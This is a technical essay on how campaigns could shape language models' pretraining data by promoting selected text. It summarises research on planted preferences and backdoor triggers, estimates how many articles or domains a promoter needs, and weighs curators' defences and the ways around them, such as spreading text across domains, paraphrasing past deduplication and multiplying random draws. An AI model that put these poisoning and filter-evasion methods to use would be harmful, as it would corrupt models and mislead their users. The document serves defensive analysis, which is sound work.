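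The number of articles a campaign needs depends heavily on whether the share or the amount of text matters more. The full Dolma 3 mix has about 5.9 trillion tokens, so 0.001% of it is 59 million tokens. That is 59,000 articles of 1,000 tokens, or about 8,500 if each article entered the mix seven times, the maximum. If the amount matters more than the share, the relevant figure may be closer to the 520,000 tokens that moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2 points. That is 520 articles, or about 75 with seven copies each.

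The lower figure is probably too optimistic for real articles. The 40 training texts for each pair all made the same simple comparison. They were only about 50 tokens long, so the largest model would have trained on each one about 260 times at the lowest rate. Dolma 3's filter for repeated passages would miss many texts this short, but deduplication would remove most repeats of a full article.

Measuring a preference between two names is also a narrow test. It doesn't show whether a model knows more about a neglected disease, mentions that disease without prompting, or gives better advice about treatment. The test questions closely resembled the training texts. The models without added text had little preference between the names, and a well-established belief might be much harder to change.

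### Earlier evidence on planted beliefs

An earlier experiment found a clearer effect after tuning. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They planted 50 product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson, and 50 factual errors, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. They then tuned the models to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people rate highly.

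The tuned models consistently favoured the planted answers on new questions about the same pairs. The planted text made up 0.1% of the training data. If it was divided evenly among the 100 comparisons, each had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the total.

That is the same share as Graf and colleagues' lowest rate, so it's surprising that the preferences persisted this clearly. Differences in the tuning data may explain it. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their planted text in the chat formats of five existing models, and found no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability to planted beliefs. The two experiments therefore had different results on whether larger models lose these preferences in tuning.

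The factual errors show that planted text can sometimes override what a model learned from other text. But most pages about Texas don't compare its area with California's, so a million planted tokens on that comparison may have outnumbered the tokens that stated it correctly. A group promoting true text would have an advantage where the rest of the web already supports its claims, though it would have less to change in the model.

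### Why 250 documents are not enough for a known subject

People discussing poisoning often cite a much smaller number, 250 documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this many could plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

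The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but 250 documents worked about equally well in both. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Using only 100 documents did not work in these experiments.

The trigger phrase in these documents was rare in ordinary text, so nearly every time it appeared in training, gibberish followed. By contrast, if a group publishes 250 accurate articles about diabetes, the model will also train on a vast number of other pages about diabetes. Adding ordinary web text to the corpus adds more of those pages, but hardly any more uses of the trigger.

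Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Again, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the training data, but further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether their pretraining triggers survive realistic instruction and safety tuning, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. Giving a balanced account of a disease is more complex than producing gibberish after a fixed phrase.

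### A formula for competition

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to calculate the effect of competing text. In its setting, a company trains a classifier on records from many people. Some of those people form a group and add a signal to their records, such as unusual formatting in a CV. They also change each record's label to the one they want the classifier to associate with the signal.

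The group succeeds to the extent that the trained classifier gives that label to other records with the signal. Hardt and colleagues prove that its success rate *S* is at least:

**S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)**

- α is the group's share of all the records.
- ξ is the largest share of ordinary records that already carry the signal.
- Δ is the largest lead that a rival label has over the group's label among ordinary records with the signal.
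- ε measures how far the company's classifier is from the best possible one.

Suppose the classifier is perfect (ε = 0) and the group supplies 0.1% of the records. Among ordinary records with the signal, 75% have a rival label and 25% have the group's label, so Δ is 0.5.

If the signal appears in only 0.001% of ordinary records, the group's success rate is at least 1 − 999 × 0.5 × 0.00001, or 99.5%. If it appears in 1% of them, the formula gives 1 − 999 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about −4, which is negative and so guarantees nothing about the success rate.

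To guarantee 90% success, the group would need 0.005% of all records in the rare case and 4.8% in the common case. Either way, it would need five records for each ordinary record with the signal. If the corpus grew twentyfold and the signal stayed equally common, the group would need 20 times as many records. If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is zero and the group has no ordinary records to outnumber, although a real model still needs enough examples to learn from.

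The value of Δ matters just as much. If ordinary records are evenly divided between two labels, Δ is zero and even a small group can determine which label a perfect classifier outputs. This may help explain why Graf and colleagues could shift their models' preferences between companies so easily, since the models started out close to neutral.

### When the group cannot change the labels

People who promote true text don't change what is true, so a second version of the formula fits them better. In this version, members add the signal only to records that already have the label they want. The guarantee becomes:

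**S ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(p × α)) × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)**

Here *p* is the lowest probability of the wanted label for any kind of ordinary record. If *p* is 0.25 and everything else stays the same, the two versions compare as follows:

| Group's method | Share needed for 90% success, rare signal | Share needed for 90% success, common signal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the signal and the label | 0.005% | 4.8% |
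| Changes only the signal | 0.03% | 30% |

In this example, keeping the original labels makes the group's task about six times as hard. Hardt and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained classifiers on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform. The group needed fewer than 100 altered CVs when it could change both the text and the labels, but a few hundred when it could change only the text. A smaller group could succeed when the researchers assigned random labels to some of the other CVs, which supports the idea that competing evidence is the main obstacle.

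### From classifiers to language models

The comparison with language models is loose, because web pages have no labels. We can treat a mention of a subject as the signal and what the page says about it as the label, but a page can say many things. The formulas calculate a group size that guarantees success, so a smaller group may still succeed.

*The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) points out that real classifiers seldom behave like the near-perfect one the formulas assume, and that a group's success depends on the training method. A perfect classifier always chooses the most common label, so a small majority can reverse its answer. A language model assigns probabilities to different answers, so its response may change more gradually. With ten promoted articles against five, as in the earlier example, a perfect classifier would always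 choose the promoted side, while a model that reproduced the mix would choose it about two thirds of the time.

Opponents can organise too. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the formulas to several groups with different aims. Each group's guarantee weakens as groups seeking a different label gain combined share relative to that group's own. Two equally determined, opposing campaigns to promote true articles might therefore leave a model's answers mostly unchanged, while reducing the share of its training data about everything else.

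### Testing selection directly

In each of the training experiments above, the researchers put text they had chosen directly into the training data. The results therefore show what happens after text has passed the filters, but not how much manipulating votes or links would affect which text passes.

A more direct test would start with fact-checked articles on both sides of a disputed question. Researchers could train one set of models on equal numbers of articles from each side and another with one side's articles sampled twice as often, keeping everything else the same. They would need several training runs for each mix, because small differences can arise by chance. They could then prompt the models to choose the most important facts and a side, both before and after tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* varies the amount of text about AI in a similar way.

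Such a test would separate the effect of selection from the effect of falsehood, which neither the scripted news nor the company comparisons can do. To test the effect of promotion as well, researchers would also have to change the articles' votes or links in a simulated crawl, run a complete curation pipeline, and train a model on its output.

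## Defences that do not depend on spotting falsehood

In the earlier example, a pipeline selected ten true articles supporting the promoted side of a question and five supporting the other. A fact-checker who read all 15 would find nothing to remove. A defence therefore has to act on the signals used to select articles, on the sources they came from, or on the balance of the finished corpus. All three also affect honest publishers.

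### Making a higher score cost more

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats selection as a game. The curator publishes a rule, and each author changes their text if they gain more from acceptance than they lose by making the change. The curator wants to judge the original texts, so the rule has to work even after authors have responded to it. In one of the paper's examples, a school favours children from homes with many books, and parents respond by filling an attic with books nobody reads.

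Suppose 100 articles have quality scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 99.5, and the curator wants the 40 that score above 60. Raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, and acceptance is worth ten units to the author. An author will therefore raise an article's score if it needs less than ten extra points to be accepted. The curator can respond by raising the threshold from 60 to 70. In the table, a "good" article is one whose original score was above 60, whether or not it is true.

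| Threshold | Authors who adapt | Good articles accepted, of 40 | Other articles accepted, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | One in ten | 40 | 1 |
| 60 | All | 40 | 10 |
| 70 | All | 40 | 0 |
| 70 | Half | 35 | 0 |
| 70 | One in ten | 31 | 0 |

If every author adapts, the higher threshold screens out all gaming. If only one in ten adapts, it excludes nine good articles for every gamed one. In this example, it makes fewer mistakes than the original threshold only when more than half of authors adapt. Most web authors have probably never thought about pretraining filters, so raising the threshold for everyone would mainly exclude their work.

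Even when everyone adapts, ten good articles take a total of 50 units of effort to get accepted, as much as five acceptances are worth. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) calls this waste the "cost of strategy". It also shows that a single threshold can treat groups unequally when editing takes less effort for one group than another. If a public relations agency could raise its articles' scores by 20 points, those that originally scored just over 50 would pass the threshold of 70, while articles from a patient group that edited nothing would need an original score of 70.

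The curator also has to know how much it costs to change a text. Hardt and colleagues show how to find a near-optimal rule efficiently when the cost of a change is how much more the new version costs than the old one. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to the weaker goal of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

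Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places, half of them labelled as spam. They assumed that some changes, such as removing a link or gaining followers, were hard for a spammer to make, and that others, such as adding words, were easy. Simulated spammers then made the best changes they could with limited effort. The method classified posts more accurately than a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming and the researchers had deliberately misjudged how hard the changes were.

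This evidence applies to true text better than evidence from a fact-checking test would, since neither the method nor the simulated spammers' behaviour depended on whether the text was true. It suggests that a pretraining filter should give less weight to length and wording and more to signals that are harder to fake. Policing fake votes and discounting links from untrusted sites make signals harder to fake, but they also leave obscure honest authors with fewer ways to qualify.

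Developers could also make a quality classifier harder to fool. To train text-scoring models to resist attacks, Tamber and colleagues altered passages slightly and penalised the model if an altered passage scored higher than the original. They also trained models to give paraphrases similar scores, which seems the natural defence against restyling, but this barely improved resistance to their attacks. Those attacks did not include rewriting a whole page in another style, so the method might still work against that. If it did, honest authors would also gain less from making their articles clearer.

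### Hiding the rule

A curator could instead keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is fragile because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from the decisions it produces.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people must guess the curator's rule from examples of accepted and rejected cases. They define the "price of opacity" as the curator's error rate when people respond to their guesses, minus the error rate when they respond to the actual rule. If the difference is positive, secrecy increases the curator's error rate.

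On artificial data, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each person saw only a few examples. The increase fell to about 30 points at around 100 examples and then levelled off. The researchers also used 20,222 applications to Prosper, a lending site, with six features that applicants could change. There the increase began at about nine points and was still about four when each simulated applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. With few examples, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants whom an open rule would have accepted.

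These losses occur because the curator has already raised the threshold, expecting people to edit their articles to meet it. In the earlier example, an author whose article scores 62 would edit it to score 70 if they knew that was the threshold. If they guess 66 and stop there, the curator rejects a good article.

Secrecy can help when the curator has not raised the threshold to allow for gaming. If the hidden threshold is 60, an author whose article scores 52 might guess that it is 56, raise the score only that far and be correctly rejected. Ghalme and colleagues confirm that hiding the rule can reduce errors, and that a curator who ignores gaming but hides the rule can sometimes do better than one who publishes the best possible rule. Secrecy is risky, however, when the threshold was designed for well-informed authors.

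Secrecy also favours people with good information. Some of the simulated loan applicants learned from their contacts on the site, and those with few contacts made worse guesses. One would have qualified without any changes, but most of her contacts had been turned down, so she altered her application and was rejected. On the web, a marketing firm can compare thousands of pages across several corpora, while a small charity may have only its own site to learn from.

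Unlike loan applicants, most web authors are not trying to be selected for training data. Secrecy itself doesn't affect authors who do nothing to get in, though a raised threshold may still exclude their work. The Prosper figures therefore show how secrecy can fail, but they don't predict how many web pages it would misclassify.

Publishing a corpus makes its filter especially easy to infer. Anyone can compare FineWeb with Common Crawl's archive to see which pages FineWeb's developers kept and which they dropped, so hiding the classifier while publishing the corpus would offer little protection. Withholding both would prevent outside audits such as Li, Haider and colleagues' count of state-media pages.

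Graf and colleagues agree that published tools help an attacker, but they leave open how much. In their rewriting test, feedback from public filters gave no significant advantage. Keeping the tools secret would therefore rule out outside audits for an uncertain benefit.

If a developer collected the pages first, then trained a new classifier and published everything, nobody could have edited those pages to suit that classifier. The developer would need another new classifier for the next corpus, and it would have to score pages differently enough from the old one to make imitation unreliable. But honest publishers would also find it harder to predict which pages would be selected.

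### Randomising the rule

A curator can publish a rule and still leave its result partly to chance. Braverman and Garg show how this can help with a simple example. Half of the candidates are good and half are poor. Poor candidates can make themselves look good, but doing so is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of acceptance by more than 50 percentage points. If the curator accepts everyone who looks good and no one else, all the poor candidates make themselves look good, and only 50% of the decisions are correct. If the curator also accepts a random half of those who look poor, looking good raises a poor candidate's chance only from 50% to 100%, so poor candidates have no reason to do it. The curator then accepts all the good candidates and rejects half of the poor ones, so 75% of the decisions are correct.

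More generally, they prove that if the effort wasted by good candidates counts against the curator, then, under their assumptions about effort, some rule that gives nobody a reason to change is at least as efficient as any other. Such a rule raises the chance of acceptance gradually with the score, so that any improvement in the score takes at least as much effort as the added chance is worth. In the 100-article example, the chance could rise by at most ten percentage points per point of quality score.

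GPT-3's random draw had this property only at lower scores. Raising a page's score from 0.5 to 0.6 added 2.2 percentage points to its chance of selection, so the change was worth making only if it cost less than 2.2% of the value of inclusion. Raising the score from 0.9 to 1.0 added 58 points, which gave writers a strong reason to edit pages that were already near the top.

Promoters can get around random selection by getting more draws for the same text. If a developer scores eight captures of a page separately and each has a 10% chance of selection, at least one gets in 57% of the time. To prevent this, the developer would have to make one draw per text and apply it to every copy. A promoter could also reuse one good template across a thousand articles, so that each improvement takes less effort than the curator assumed.

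A random rule also works only if authors trust the curator to stick to it. Once authors stop changing their texts, a fixed threshold would select better articles, so the curator is tempted to go back to one, and authors who expect that start gaming again. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest adding noise to the information the curator sees. In the same example, a fixed rule applied to suitably noisy information also gets 75% of decisions right. A pretraining team might do this by scoring a random extract from each page, though an honest article could then fail because its extract happened to be dull.

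In one of their models, noise also removed the difference in accuracy between two equally qualified groups with different costs. These mathematical results apply to candidates described by a single number, whereas text has many features that an author can change. A developer who used either method would also accept some poor text or reject some good text by chance.

### Limiting the share of any one source

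A curator can also limit how much a successful campaign gains. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 articles on a topic, of which 3,000 come from one domain and 7,000 from sites with fewer than 20 each. A cap of 100 articles per domain would cut the large domain's share from 30% to 1.4%, since 100 / 7,100 = 0.014. The promoter can recover by spreading the articles over more domains:

| Promoter's target share | Articles needed | Domains needed, cap of 100 | Domains needed, cap of 20 |
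|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 778 | 8 | 39 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 30 | 150 |
| 50% | 7,000 | 70 | 350 |

A cap therefore works well against one large publisher but poorly against a network of small ones. With a cap of 100 articles per site, the Pravda network's roughly 150 sites could still place 15,000 articles, which would make up 68% of this topic if all of them passed the other filters. A cap would also miss text that many other sites copy, as happened with most of the state-coordinated documents that Waight and colleagues found.

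Counting by owner instead of by domain would close part of this gap, but owners can hide which domains are theirs. The cap also penalises honest archives. If the large domain in the example were a medical repository, the cap would remove 2,900 accurate papers from it and nothing from a promoter with 30 domains.

Ordinary deduplication looks for shared wording, so a promoter can avoid it by paraphrasing. A curator could instead deduplicate by meaning, comparing embeddings and keeping one article from each close group. That would weaken a campaign that restated one article 50 times across different domains. It could also reduce 50 independent reports of the same side effect to one, discarding some of the evidence that the side effect is real.

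Developers can fix each topic's share of the corpus in advance with quotas, as the Olmo team did. A flood of gardening articles can then displace other gardening articles but not medical ones. The 24 topics in Dolma 3 are too broad to protect the balance on a single disputed question. A quota for each side of the question would restore the five-to-five balance in the 15-article example, but someone would have to decide which questions have two sides and which sides deserve equal space.

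Quotas for small categories also make text there more valuable to a promoter. *TildeOpen LLM* repeated text in smaller languages and sampled languages evenly during the first 7.5% and last 25% of training, which keeps English from crowding them out. Its data included 9.8 billion distinct tokens of Latvian and 77.5 billion of Russian, so a promoter would need only about an eighth as much text to make up 0.1% of the Latvian part as to make up 0.1% of the Russian part. The developers also repeated Latvian text 2.35 times on average but did not repeat Russian text. The same weighting gives honest Latvian publishers more influence, as the developers intended.

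A curator could also require several signals to agree. Suppose a promoted article has a 40% chance of passing a link test and a 40% chance of passing a classifier, while an honest article has a 60% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, requiring both lowers the promoted article's chance to 16% and the honest article's to 36%. The honest article is then 2.25 times as likely to be kept as the promoted one, up from 1.5 times with a single test, but the corpus loses 40% of the honest articles that one test would have kept.

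Requiring text to pass two quality signals helps less if one action can raise both. The same rewrite may raise the scores from two classifiers built on the same embedding model, and a popular article may attract both votes and links. Votes and text scores are probably more independent, but an accurate article that few people have seen would fail the vote test.

### Tracking where text came from

Provenance is the record of where a text came from and how it reached the page. Graf and colleagues propose three ways to use it against planted comments but tested none of them.

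- **Treating comments separately.** Extraction software could remove reader comments or put them through stricter filters. This would stop a comment from benefiting from the quality of the article above it, but it could also discard an expert's correction.
- **Giving less weight to open pages.** A curator could flag or downweight pages that let anyone post without an account. The accurate articles on those pages might lose weight along with the comments.
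- **Comparing snapshots.** A curator could compare crawls of the same page and treat new comments as a higher risk. A lively, honest discussion would also trigger this check.

None of the three would affect an existing article whose supporters organised votes or links for it. Snapshot comparison could be adapted to catch this by looking for sudden changes in a site's links or a domain's subject matter. Most sites' link ranks change slowly, so a sharp rise would stand out, but the rank of a charity mentioned on national television might rise just as sharply.

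Website software could also block automated comments. Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85.2% of the pages with comments. If every WordPress site did so and nothing else changed, the chance of placing text through a random page would fall from 0.13% to about 0.02%. Attackers would probably move to other platforms or register accounts, and readers who prefer to comment anonymously would lose a way to take part.

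Curators can also audit selected sources and penalise organised promotion when they find it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that the usual models leave out the risk of an audit. The size of the penalty matters. In the 100-article example, acceptance was worth ten units of effort to an author, so a 5% chance of losing it is an average loss of half a unit, which hardly changes how much effort the author will make. If the curator also excluded the author from the next nine corpora, the possible loss would be 100 units and the average loss five, so the author would work for a rise of only about five points.

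Heavy penalties create a new way to attack honest publishers. A rival could buy conspicuous fake links to a charity's website and then report the charity. The curator would need evidence of who bought the links, and the site's text and link counts seldom provide it.

Outsiders can also audit an open corpus, using search tools to count how many documents share a source, a phrase or an unusual error. They usually find a skew after someone has trained a model on the text, but the developer can correct the next version. Auditing a single corpus does little direct harm to publishers, unless a developer removes every source that looks unusual without checking why.

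### TildeOpen's removal of Russian-language topics

*TildeOpen LLM* reviewed the 300 most common domains in each language and blocked sites linked to propaganda. It then removed whole subjects from its Russian text, including history, war and LGBT issues. It found these subjects using latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together.

This step removed about 5% of the Russian documents. In FineWeb-2, one of the model's sources, known state-media sites supplied only 1% of Russian pages, and the developers had already blocked many propaganda domains, so most of the removed documents probably came from other sites. Some may have repeated state wording, but vocabulary alone can't distinguish a ministry's account of a war from an exiled journalist's, or a denunciation of gay people from a support group's advice.

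One could object that this is also steering. The developers disliked the balance of opinion in Russian text and changed what their model would learn, just as an outside campaign might. They probably also removed some independent Russian writing.

In reply, the developers' stated reason is that Russian state-controlled media pollute the public web, and through it language models, with propaganda. Leaving the text alone would have passed that influence on. The developers also disclosed what they did, unlike those who run covert campaigns, so readers can dispute the decision. Their model could still learn about these subjects from the other 33 languages.

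That reply gives a good reason to intervene but doesn't justify removing entire subjects. Equal sampling would be a narrower remedy. If 95 of 100 articles took one side, a curator could keep five from each side. This would still discard 90 articles, and someone would have to label the sides, but it would keep the five dissenting articles, which removing the whole topic would not.

It is also unclear how the filter changed the model, because the benchmarks in *TildeOpen LLM* cover grammar, reading comprehension and school-type knowledge, which wouldn't reveal a change in the model's political answers. A promoter who knew about the filter could also place a political message in an article about football or travel, whose vocabulary would put it in a different group.

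### Tests against opponents who adapt

A defence can look effective because nobody has tried to get around it. The table shows how far researchers have tested each defence against someone who adapts to it.

| Defence | Evidence | Tested against an adaptive opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Raised threshold | Spam posts from Apontador | Yes, with simulated spammers |
| Hidden rule | Artificial data and loan applications | Yes, with simulated applicants |
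| Random or noisy rule | Proofs and small examples | Only in theory |
| Training a text scorer to resist edits | Attacks on retrievers, rerankers and reward models | Yes, but not on a pretraining filter |
| Source caps, quotas, deduplication by meaning, agreeing signals | Arithmetic examples above | No |
| Comment handling and snapshot checks | Proposals by Graf and colleagues | No |
| Removal by topic | Use in TildeOpen's training data | No |

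The simulated opponents in the first two rows always made the best change they could find under a fixed formula. Real promoters can invent changes the formula leaves out, such as moving to another website.

Tamber and colleagues came closest to testing edits of real text, because their attacks searched for whatever changes raised a model's score. In an equivalent test of a source cap, the opponent would learn the limit and then register new domains, and researchers would count how many it needed to recover the original share.
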